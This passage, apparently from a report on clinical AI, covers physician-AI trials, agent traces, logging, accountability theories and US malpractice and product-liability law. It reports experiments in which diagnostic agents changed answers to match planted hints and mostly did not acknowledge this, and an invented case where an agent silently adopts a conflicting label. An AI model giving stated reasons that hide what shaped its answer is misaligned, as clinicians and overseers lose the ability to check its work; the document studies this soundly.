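The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of each case that matter most for the patient. Among physicians who answered first, revision raised the score for these parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

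Anchoring also affected the model. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. Instructions to disregard the physician's answers did not always work, so the model's second opinion was not fully independent. A hospital could avoid this by having the software obtain the model's answer separately and show it only after the physician has committed to an answer.

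The trial provides no evidence that answering first makes physicians more accurate. When the model scores higher than the physicians, staying close to its answer tends to help. Answering first is still useful because, as with an agent, a record of the first answer lets a hospital measure how often its staff give up correct answers or reject good advice.

Physicians made the final decision in both groups, and neither group scored higher than the model alone. The cases were written summaries with the history, examination and test results already collected, so the trial left out much of what a physician does. The model is also old by current standards, and the gap might have been wider with a newer one.

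### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how wide that gap can be. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) described a further comparison, in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the journal, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

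The earlier calculation for an agent that overrides a classifier also applies to a physician who makes the final decision. If their errors are independent, then in 1,000 of the emergency cases the system is right and the physician wrong in 424, while the physician is right and the system wrong in 94. Suppose the physician overrules the system in 30% of the 94 cases but only 10% of the 424. This corrects 28 wrong diagnoses but replaces 42 correct ones with wrong ones, reducing the number of correct diagnoses from 800 to 786. To increase that number on average, the physician would have to be more than four and a half times as likely to overrule the system when it is wrong as when it is right.

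On tasks like these, the clinician's knowledge and the patient's preferences are better reasons for having a human decide last than average accuracy, which is a poor one. In a simulation, the system can ask for all the information that the right answer depends on, but in a clinic, the doctor may know something the system does not, such as that the patient takes blood thinners, or may notice that a glucose value of 11 makes no sense in the stated unit. The final judgement should also take account of the patient's preferences, which a higher diagnostic score does not determine.

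The calculation also assumes that the clinician can only choose between two answers. But a clinician who disagrees with the classifier about a polyp can remove the polyp and let a pathologist decide. This has little downside, and the clinician doesn't have to be more accurate than the classifier. Giving clinicians the final decision is probably most useful when they can respond to doubt by getting more evidence.

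### Checking the work through a trace

To know when to doubt an agent, a clinician needs some view of how it reached its answer. The trace is supposed to provide this. Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, built an agent for chest CT scans with the aim of letting clinicians inspect every step. It works as follows:

1. A model called CT-Chat, which accepts whole CT scans, writes a draft report.
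2. A language model with 14 billion parameters goes through a checklist of nine areas that radiologists routinely assess, such as the lung tissue. A radiologist corrected the checklist after another language model had drafted it.
3. For each item, the agent decides what to ask and which of ten tools to call. The tools include a classifier for 18 diseases, programs that outline organs or fluid, programs that select and adjust single slices, and models that answer questions about the images.
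4. The agent adds each finding to a running set of notes, and finally turns the notes into a report.

The group trained the agent with reinforcement learning, comparing eight attempts at each scan. The reward combined report quality with several measures of tool use, including whether the sequence of calls was coherent. When the researchers left out the reward for the sequence, the agent stopped following the checklist. An orderly trace calls for some caution, because rewarding coherent steps does not ensure that those steps determined the answer.

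On the main test set, the agent's macro-F1 was 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's, a relative gain of 35.4%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the 18 diseases, so rare diseases count as much as common ones. These figures imply scores of about 16% for CT-Chat and 22% for the agent, which still leaves many missed or false findings for a radiologist to correct. The agent also did better than CT-Chat on scans from another hospital system.

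Roschewitz and colleagues then tested whether the trace would reveal an outside influence. For each of 1,000 scans, they picked one disease and added a hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". They ran each scan once with a correct hint and once with a wrong one, and compared both results with a run without a hint.

When the hint was wrong, the agent kept 83.7% of the answers it had got right without a hint, while CT-Chat kept 58.9% of its own. The tools probably helped, because their outputs gave the agent something to compare with the hint. In the cases where a hint, right or wrong, had changed the agent's answer to match it, the report or the trace included an acknowledgement of the hint's influence 37.0% of the time. Roschewitz and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit, because the language model used to find acknowledgements made some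 mistakes.

CT-Chat never acknowledged a hint, but it produces only a report and has no trace in which to mention one, so the comparison makes the agent look better than it should. For a clinician, it matters more that at least 63% of the changed answers had no acknowledgement anywhere in the trace that the hint had altered the result. Agents also rarely mentioned conflicts in the earlier tests with falsified findings.

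### Logs and stated reasons

A trace contains two kinds of material that look alike on the screen. Ordinary software writes the log of tool calls, which records the program that ran, its input and its output, so an entry of "hyperplastic, 0.62" means the classifier returned that result. The language model generates the stated reasons, which may not describe what produced the answer. If the agent writes that it found a smooth surface typical of a harmless polyp, the surface may still have played no part in its answer.

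Even a perfect log cannot establish that the classifier's result changed the agent's advice, though it can establish that the agent received the result. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the case with a different result and see whether the advice changes, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with their hints. This is possible only if the log holds enough detail to reproduce the original run.

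Published proposals cover part of what needs to be recorded. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) want a record of the data sources and guidelines the agent used, the options it rejected, the steps clinicians approved and their reasons for departing from its advice. In *From Agents to Governance*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the prompts, the tool calls and every human override. An external classifier requires five more specific entries, in addition to any other records the law obliges a hospital to keep.

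| Entry | Example from the polyp case | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The exact image file and the time of capture | Whether the classifier received this polyp or a different frame |
| Preprocessing | Cropped to the polyp, resized, colours rescaled | Whether a step cut off or distorted part of the polyp |
| Model version | The classifier's name and version number | Whether a repeat run uses the same network |
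| Score | Hyperplastic 0.62, adenoma 0.38 | Whether the result was borderline |
| Operating threshold | Adenoma at 0.6 or above | Whether another setting would have changed the label |

For a table of patient records, the preprocessing entry should include the units. In the invented diabetes example, the entry would show at once that the classifier had treated 11 mmol/L as 11 mg/dL. The model version matters because hospitals update their software and sometimes reverse the update. Cao and colleagues imagine an agent for discharge summaries that becomes less accurate after the hospital changes its note template, so a manager restores the previous version. Anyone who later examines a summary from that period needs to know which version wrote it.

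The hospital should also record the clinician's first answer, if there was one, what the screen displayed, how long it was open before approval, and why the clinician accepted or rejected the advice. Pesapane suggests writing one line for every disagreement, which after a year would show where the tool fails in that department. A count of overrides is harder to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that a rate near zero may mean that clinicians approve everything without looking, or that the classifier is so accurate that they have little to correct. The hospital can tell which by checking a sample of approved cases against pathology results, including cases in which nobody disagreed.

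## Who should be accountable: the arguments

With a good log, an investigator can find out which step failed in the invented polyp case. Deciding who should answer for the failure is harder, because it depends on what each person owed the patient and what they could have known. People who disagree about this also often use the word "responsible" in different senses.

### What "responsible" can mean

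*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) separates causing an outcome from having duties, deserving blame and being liable. Accountability differs from all of these. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* builds on Bovens's definition of accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to others who may question it, judge it and impose consequences.

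These can fall on different parties. Suppose a manager at the company that made the polyp classifier knew the classifier often misread polyps under 5 mm and kept this out of the documentation, and the hospital and the doctor relied on that documentation in good faith.

| Term | Meaning | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Contributing to the outcome | The manager, both developers, the hospital and the doctor |
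| Professional duty | The obligations that come with a role | The doctor, to act in the patient's interest; the manager, to report known faults |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame (or praise) | The manager |
| Accountability | Having to explain and face the consequences | The doctor and the hospital at first; the manager once the omission comes to light |
| Liability | A legal obligation to compensate | Possibly the company or the hospital |

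In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Giubilini (2025) uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain how a doctor can be accountable without being to blame. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes nobody either, because drivers have an obligation to avoid hitting people, but nobody has a general obligation to guard against vases behind doors. Doctors have an obligation to protect their patients from harm, so a doctor who misses a cancer has to explain why, though the explanation may be good enough that no sanction follows.

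### The clinician who approved the decision

The most familiar view is that the doctor answers for the result:

1. A clinician answers for the decisions they make about a patient's care.
2. Relying on a piece of software is one of those decisions.
3. The doctor relied on the agent's note and left the polyp in place.

In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study from October 2026, most respondents thought healthcare professionals should be fully responsible for the use of AI in medical decisions. Some cardiologists hesitated to accept this responsibility because they could not see how the algorithm worked or control its errors.

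*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) discusses a defence of the second premise by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for it. He argues that hospital staff who use software to run a lottery for a scarce treatment are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that these staff had already decided to leave the choice to chance and used the software only to carry out that decision, whereas a doctor who consults a classifier is still trying to find out what to do. This reply seems right, so the lottery example can't show that the doctor bears all of the responsibility.

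A more serious objection is that the doctor may have lacked the knowledge and control that would make blame fair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of its cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had designed the control room and cut corners on maintenance. A doctor who sees the word "hyperplastic" but not the score of 0.62 also lacks the most important figure.

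Defenders of the clinician's accountability can answer that they are asking for an explanation, not assigning blame. The doctor might satisfy the patient and the professional body by explaining that the hospital had good evidence that the classifier was more accurate than its doctors. This reply works, but it concedes that somebody else may deserve the blame and will have to correct the fault. It also assumes that those who hear the explanation will distinguish accountability from blame, which the press and the public often failed to do in Elish's cases.

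Blame sometimes falls on the machine or its manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits, and a *New York Times* headline attributed an overdose to a "Computer Mistake". Elish notes that months of inquiries had preceded the publicity and that the software had plainly malfunctioned. By contrast, she says the system at Three Mile Island performed as designed. If she is right, clinicians are most exposed to blame when the software works as designed and a patient still comes to harm.

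### Whoever could foresee and prevent the harm

A second view makes accountability depend on where the fault was:

1. It is fair to hold people to account for a harm only as far as they could foresee it and act to prevent it.
2. In a chain of components, different people can foresee and prevent different faults.
3. So each party should answer for the faults that it was in a position to prevent.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, states the first premise more exactly. People are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, as long as they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, an agent's developer who removes the score from the doctor's screen can be accountable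 without having foreseen this patient's case, if some doctor was likely to act on a borderline label.

Each party may control too little to be held accountable. The classifier's developer doesn't decide what the agent does with a label, and the agent's developer may have no access to the classifier's training data. The hospital may see neither company's code, and the doctor sees only a note. Thompson (1980) described this difficulty, now known as the problem of many hands, among government officials. So many of them contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* found the same worry among clinicians, who didn't think that responsibility disappears when AI is involved but found it harder to tell who was responsible.

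Thompson rejects some of the excuses people can make when many have contributed to a harm. The doctor, for example, might say that any colleague would have approved the same note. If this excused the doctor, it would excuse each colleague in turn, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. Even so, he accepts that individual mistakes often do not fully account for the harm, which can be out of proportion to all of them put together.

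Investigators may also be unable to prove whose mistake it was. *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a study of chains of language-model agents, points out that no shared trace exists where a chain crosses from one organisation to another. Automated methods for finding the cause of a failure work much better with full traces than with outputs alone.

Thompson proposes asking who is responsible for how an organisation is set up, as well as who caused a particular outcome. He holds people accountable if they know that a structure is faulty and have the power to change it but don't. Because past designers may have left, he recommends appointing overseers in advance, with a duty to watch for structural faults and to correct them or recommend changes. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which tend to conflict. In a hospital, the people who understand an agent best may be the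 ones who built it or argued for buying it.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly proposes that before anyone may use a clinical AI system, a document must name who is responsible for development, integration, local validation, monitoring, incident review and training, and who has the authority to suspend use. This is a good answer for future patients. But if the hospital had appointed nobody when the polyp was misread, Thompson's view supports at most holding its managers accountable for that omission.

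### A responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some machines there is nobody whom others could fairly hold responsible:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines learn, and neither their makers nor their users can predict what they will do.
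3. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

Matthias starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, but no manual can list everything a learning machine will do. One of his examples is a system for detecting lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks nobody can justly hold the programmers responsible for a false alarm if the system's limits are known beforehand.

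The second premise fits the polyp classifier only in part. Neural networks are opaque even when they are fixed, but Matthias is most concerned with machines that go on learning in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. The polyp classifier doesn't change between patients, and the hospital can measure its error rate beforehand. An agent like EATS fits the premise better because its choice of tools depends on its memory of earlier cases. Matthias also considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this because the lung cancer system was meant for places without experts, whereas in the polyp case an expert performs the colonoscopy.

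The main objection is that people chose to use the machine. If a hospital knows that the label "hyperplastic" is wrong one time in four and lets doctors rely on it anyway, it can hardly call the next error unpredictable. Matthias answers that an error rate guarantees nothing about any single case, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He is right that nobody could have said which patient would get the wrong label, but on Thompson's standard it is enough to foresee that errors of this kind will happen. The people who chose to deploy the machine are therefore responsible for its errors if they deployed it carelessly, though perhaps not if they were careful.

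Lang and colleagues describe a case that may leave a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is morally responsible for the harm. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Someone could deny that there is a gap by arguing that nobody did wrong, because the system met an accepted standard, such as being right 97.5% of the time. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes the standard is good enough. Someone could also trace the error back to whoever chose to use the system, but they reply that causing a harm is not enough to make a person morally responsible for it.

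Lang and colleagues propose that the parties voluntarily share responsibility. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system's part in the decision and answer for the harm, possibly with compensation, while developers would try to anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. The proposal is weak because it depends on goodwill. Lang and colleagues think refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, which gives a company under financial pressure little reason to agree.

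Giubilini's distinctions remove much of the disagreement. There may well be no one to blame after a careful deployment, but the radiologist is still accountable because he had a duty to the patient and has to explain what he did.

### The hospital or vendor, regardless of fault

Matthias mentions another way to deal with accidents that are nobody's fault, which is for society to share the cost through taxes and insurance. A related proposal places the cost on the organisations behind the system:

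1. Patients should not have to prove which component failed, or bear the loss themselves when nobody was to blame.
2. The hospital and the vendor chose to use or sell the system, and they have the money to pay and the power to change it.
3. So one of them should answer for the whole system, whether or not anyone was at fault.

Thompson sees two advantages in holding an organisation responsible. It avoids blaming individuals unfairly, and it places responsibility on the party best able to compensate and reform. It also doesn't require deciding whether a hospital can be a moral agent, because a court or regulator can fine the hospital either way.

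He objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because careful and careless staff would then be in the same position, which weakens the incentive to take care. Cost is another problem. Suppose doctors working alone cause 60 serious injuries a year, and the hospital pays only for the 10 in which a doctor was careless. A new system would reduce the injuries to 50, but the hospital would have to pay for all of them. Its payments would rise from 10 to 50, so it might decide against the safer system. Lang and colleagues suggest that clinicians need not be worse off legally with a more accurate tool, because there will be fewer errors. That is true only if the same rule applies with and without the tool.

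One reply to the cost problem is to pay for injuries regardless of fault in ordinary care too, so that the safer system would reduce the payments from 60 to 50. This would be a far larger reform than a rule for AI. The incentive problem is easier to solve, because the hospital can compensate the patient and still hold a careless doctor to account. Thompson supports doing both. The proposal also has to specify whether the vendor or the hospital pays first. The vendor can correct a fault in every hospital at once, but only the hospital knows its own patients. If the rule leaves this open, the patient will be caught in a dispute over which of them should pay.

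### Whether the agent could be accountable

An agent can meet part of Bovens's definition, since it can produce an explanation for others to judge. That explanation may be unreliable, because agents in the experiments described earlier rarely mentioned what had changed their answers. A bigger obstacle is that an accountable party must also be able to face consequences. As Giubilini points out, nobody can morally blame a tool, sanction it professionally or punish it legally. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* likewise holds that AI systems can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because they are neither moral agents nor legal persons.

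A hospital can withdraw an agent or have it retrained, and these are arguably consequences for the agent. They may prevent the next mistake, but they don't compensate the patient, and the hospital or the developer pays for them.

Treating the agent as if it could answer for its decisions can also obscure the humans responsible for it. *LAAF* (2026) observes that people affected by such a system deal with the software first, so the software appears responsive while those humans are harder to see. A second language model is not a dependable auditor either. In *Audit Without Verification*, the auditing models rarely made an accusation unless an earlier agent had raised the problem, but they accepted a substantial fraction of false accusations.

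### Documented cases

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for a more practical problem than the one Matthias describes. Institutions often fail to make clear who is responsible for designing, buying, validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system, or people don't carry out their duties. If everyone did their job, this problem would be solved, but the gap Matthias describes could remain.

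Agyei distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and stresses that the vacuum doesn't mean there is no applicable law. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, also finds that people often confuse the different kinds of accountability. In one study it cites, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

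One of Agyei's four documented cases is the Epic sepsis model described earlier. Doctors could not have measured its failures from single alerts, but a hospital can by comparing a year of alerts with the final diagnoses. The case is hard to reconcile with holding only the clinician accountable. It fits much better with the view that accountability depends on foresight and control.

Another case is an algorithm that put Black patients at a disadvantage because it used cost to estimate patients' risk. If one group receives less care than another for the same illness, its costs are lower and its members look healthier than they are. The fault lies in the developer's choice of what to predict, which is made before any clinician sees a score. The remaining cases are IBM's Watson for Oncology and a screening programme for diabetic eye disease in Thailand.

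Agyei proposes a framework that covers a system's whole life, including the investigation of incidents and redress for patients. It is a proposal, and the law doesn't yet impose all of the duties in it. The American Medical Association published its own division of responsibility in October 2026, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

### Six versions of the polyp case

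In each of these versions, the polyp is an adenoma, the doctor leaves it in place, and there is one main fault:

- **Preprocessing:** The agent crops the image and cuts off the part that shows the adenoma.
- **Routing:** The agent picks a network trained on images taken under a different kind of light, because the tool description doesn't mention the light.
- **Classifier:** The network is much less accurate on small polyps than its developer stated, and the developer had never tested it on them.
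- **Deference:** The agent first reads the image as an adenoma, then adopts the label "hyperplastic" and doesn't mention the conflict.
- **Management plan:** The label is "adenoma", but the agent copies the seven-to-ten-year interval from the guideline and leaves out that the doctor should remove the polyp first.
- **Approval:** The note advises removal. The doctor has time to read it but approves it unread.

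The table shows whom each view would hold to account. For the responsibility gap, it shows whether there is anyone to blame.

| Fault | The clinician who approved | Foresight and control | Responsibility gap | Regardless of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Doctor | Agent's developer | No gap: ordinary testing would have found the fault | Hospital or vendor |
| Routing | Doctor | Agent's developer; hospital if it skipped local tests | Partial gap: the description was faulty, but the agent's choice was hard to predict | Hospital or vendor |
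| Classifier | Doctor | Classifier's developer | No gap: the developer made an untested claim | Hospital or vendor |
| Deference | Doctor | Agent's developer, who could have made the software report conflicts | Probable gap: nobody could predict this change of answer | Hospital or vendor |
| Management plan | Doctor | Doctor and agent's developer | No gap: the doctor knows that adenomas need removing | Hospital or vendor |
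| Approval | Doctor | Doctor | No gap: the doctor had knowledge and control | Hospital or vendor |

The views come closest to agreeing on the approval and management plan versions, where the doctor had the relevant knowledge and could have acted on it. A hospital that has to pay regardless of fault could still discipline the doctor. None of the views makes the agent accountable, and all are compatible with the doctor owing the patient an explanation in all six versions. The views differ most on preprocessing, routing and deference, where the doctor had little chance of seeing the fault.

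The hospital has to find the fault to know what needs repair, and the view based on foresight and control requires it to do so. Always holding the doctor to account, or always making the hospital or vendor pay, is simple but doesn't identify the fault.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the component that failed in a system of agents, attributes a failure to a later component if that component was meant to catch the earlier error and could still have corrected it. This rule would attribute all six failures to the doctor's approval, because the doctor was supposed to check the note and could have removed the polyp from it. The rule makes sense for debugging software, but applied to people it would create a moral crumple zone wherever the checker lacked the evidence, skill, time or freedom that a real approval requires.

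### When every component meets its specification

In a seventh version, the classifier and the agent both perform as their developers promised. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Its developer assumed that doctors would continue to remove every polyp and send it to a pathologist. The agent gives advice that follows the guidelines for whatever label the classifier returns. The doctor follows the hospital's instructions, which allow staff to leave small polyps in place if the label is "hyperplastic".

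At the error rates in the earlier example of two clinics, if half of small polyps are adenomas, a "hyperplastic" label is wrong 11% of the time, just above the American limit. That error rate was acceptable while doctors removed every polyp, because a pathologist could catch the mistakes. Combining the classifier with the agent removes this safeguard, since doctors who follow the agent's advice leave the mislabelled adenomas in the patients.

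*What's my role?* (2024) lists three ways duties can fail: nobody has been given the duty, several parties have it, or nobody has communicated it. Here, the classifier's developer did not communicate the assumption about pathologists. Each company could show that its own product worked, but nobody had the task of checking the combination.

Approval is a poor basis for blaming the doctor in this version, since the doctor followed both the guidelines and the hospital's rules. The hospital should answer for not having calculated the risk, so there is no real responsibility gap. It chose to connect the two products and wrote the instructions for using them, which put it in the best position to do the calculation. The calculation takes a few minutes and needs only the published error rates and the share of adenomas among the hospital's small polyps. If a vendor had sold the classifier and the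 agent together for this purpose, most of the duty to calculate the risk would move to the vendor, though the hospital would still have to supply the share of adenomas among its own patients.

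## Who is liable under current law

In the United States and the European Union, most patients' claims for compensation are for negligence (careless conduct by a person or organisation) or product liability (a defect in something a company supplied). Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly apply general rules and reason from disputes about older software.

### Negligence and the standard of care

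To win a negligence claim in an American court, a patient must prove that each of these is more likely than not:

1. The doctor or hospital owed the patient a duty of care.
2. The doctor or hospital fell short of that duty.
3. This caused an injury.
4. The injury led to a loss that money can compensate.

The first point is rarely disputed. The second depends on the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same situation. Expert witnesses describe that standard to the jury. Clinical guidelines are evidence of it but usually aren't conclusive.

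The doctor in the invented polyp case is in a weak position. Doctors still usually remove small polyps and send them to a pathologist, so the patient's expert could say that a competent doctor would have removed this one whatever the software returned. The doctor could reply that the hospital allowed staff to rely on the label and that the screen didn't show the score of 0.62. Those facts would support a claim against the hospital but might not clear the doctor.

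W. Nicholson Price and colleagues argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that, under this rule, the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, because juries measure doctors against ordinary practice (summarised in Ridley, *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). A doctor who follows the software away from ordinary practice takes a legal risk, while one who ignores an unusual but correct recommendation is fairly safe. This discourages doctors from using AI where it would improve on what they already do. However, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor who ignored a widely used classifier would have to justify that choice.

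The polyp claim may fail on the third point anyway. Most small adenomas never become cancer, and a patient who stays healthy has no injury to sue over. If doctors find a cancer in the same stretch of bowel nine years later, the patient must show that it probably grew from this polyp and not from another that nobody saw. The claim may also be too late, because many states end the right to sue a fixed number of years after the treatment, even if the patient could not have known about the mistake. This patient's next colonoscopy is in ten years, after the limit would generally have passed in Illinois (four years) and Georgia (five years).

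A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, although many American doctors work as independent contractors. It can also be liable for breaching its own duties, which include taking reasonable care in choosing and maintaining equipment. If the hospital told doctors they could rely on the label "hyperplastic" but had not calculated how often that label would be wrong, the patient's lawyers could argue that the instruction itself was negligent.

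### Product liability

A claim about a defective product can succeed even if the patient cannot show what any particular employee did wrong. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect means one copy departs from the design, which is rare in software. A design defect makes every copy unreasonably dangerous, and in many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. Claims about design and warnings often resemble negligence claims in practice, because they depend on what was reasonable.

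In the polyp case, the patient could easily propose an alternative design for the agent, since its developer could have had it display the score. Proposing one for the classifier would be harder, because the patient would need evidence that a reasonable alternative, such as a network trained on more small polyps, would have labelled this particular polyp correctly. Medical Brief quotes Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, as saying that patients may struggle to get information about how a product works, to propose a better design and to prove that the AI caused the outcome.

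American courts have often treated software as a service, which falls outside product liability, though this is changing. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs argued that the defective user interface of a drug-management program had misled physicians, and the court held that the claim was viable. The American Council on Science and Health describes the case in its summary of a review of 51 software cases that had a "human in the loop". The ruling is encouraging for patients, but a neural network's choice between two kinds of polyp is much harder to explain to a jury than a confusing screen.

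Developers have another defence when a doctor makes the final decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The developer of the polyp agent could point to a similar clause and to the doctor's approval of the note. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. He was describing AI in general, so his remark doesn't show that these licence clauses no longer protect developers of medical software.

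Federal regulation can also block a claim. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the riskiest devices only after a full review of their safety and effectiveness. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval rules out most state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. Most AI imaging software reaches the market by an easier route called clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Patients can generally still sue over a cleared device.

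### Why doctors and hospitals usually face the claim

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that providers in most states are "the liable party should something go wrong with a patient", whether or not they used AI. The practical reasons are that the patient knows who the doctor is, the doctor has malpractice insurance, and a lawyer can argue that the doctor fell below the standard of care without examining any software.

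The public also tends to blame the doctor. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins research that found people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a perception that the human operator controls the technology. Elish made a similar argument in describing moral crumple zones.

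Some official bodies have placed more responsibility on doctors. According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards because they would make physicians solely liable for harm from these tools. The AMA explains that a federal non-discrimination rule also requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. That will be difficult for a doctor who has no information about a classifier's training data.

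A hospital can estimate which uses of a classifier are likely to lead to claims. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists four factors to consider: how likely an error is, whether anyone could catch it, how much harm it could do, and how easily the patient could win a case. The risk is fairly low when a classifier helps a doctor decide which polyps to inspect more closely. It is higher when the same classifier leads doctors to leave polyps in place, because the tissue never reaches a pathologist who could catch an error.

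### Jurors and the doctor who overrides the software

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. Bettelheim reports that mock jurors considered two simulated malpractice suits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. One patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible damage, and the other died of lung cancer. The researchers compared cases in which the AI had also missed the abnormality with cases in which it had flagged it.

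When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. In both cases, fewer jurors sided with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer also sided with the patient if they also learned the AI's error rate.

The two percentages don't measure how much difference the AI made, since many jurors would sympathise with a badly injured patient anyway. A simulation also leaves out much of a real trial, and most malpractice claims end without a verdict. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it matters to doctors deciding whether to disagree with a classifier.

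Suppose a radiologist sees no bleed on 100 scans that software has flagged, but three of the patients do have one. If the radiologist trusts their own reading every time, 97 patients avoid an unnecessary follow-up and three may have grounds to sue. A jury in one of those three cases will hear that a computer found the bleed and the doctor dismissed it, but won't hear about the other 97 patients. A radiologist who thought only about lawsuits would order all 100 follow-ups. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

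An error rate helps the doctor only if it explains the decision. In this example, the relevant figure is that 97% of the flags the radiologist rejected were false. The software's specificity could still be excellent if it had examined many thousands of healthy patients. For polyps, the equivalent figure is how often each label is wrong. A hospital that keeps these figures for its own patients can give them to its doctors and their lawyers.

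Bernstein and colleagues have also found that checking the AI's results twice could reduce a doctor's legal risk, though Bettelheim questions whether doctors have the time. The safest course is clearer for a polyp, because a doctor takes much more legal risk by rejecting the label "adenoma" and leaving the polyp in place than by rejecting the label "hyperplastic" and removing it, as usual practice recommends.

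In the experiment's invented case, the doctor accepted the AI's wrong label. The experiment suggests that jurors would be more lenient toward this doctor than toward one who dismissed a warning. This is bad for patients, because a doctor can seem more careful by making the same mistake as the software.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

In October 2026, the AMA published a liability framework that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and the patient when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control. Tanner reports the underlying principle that accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand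 a tool's risks and prevent the harm. This is close to the view, described earlier, that bases accountability on foresight and control.

Earlier AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, applied this principle to two situations. Under that policy, whoever requires the use of an AI system should accept all resulting liability, and developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment should accept liability for misdiagnosis. Neither rule settles the polyp case, because the hospital allowed doctors to rely on the label but did not require it, and a doctor approved the note.

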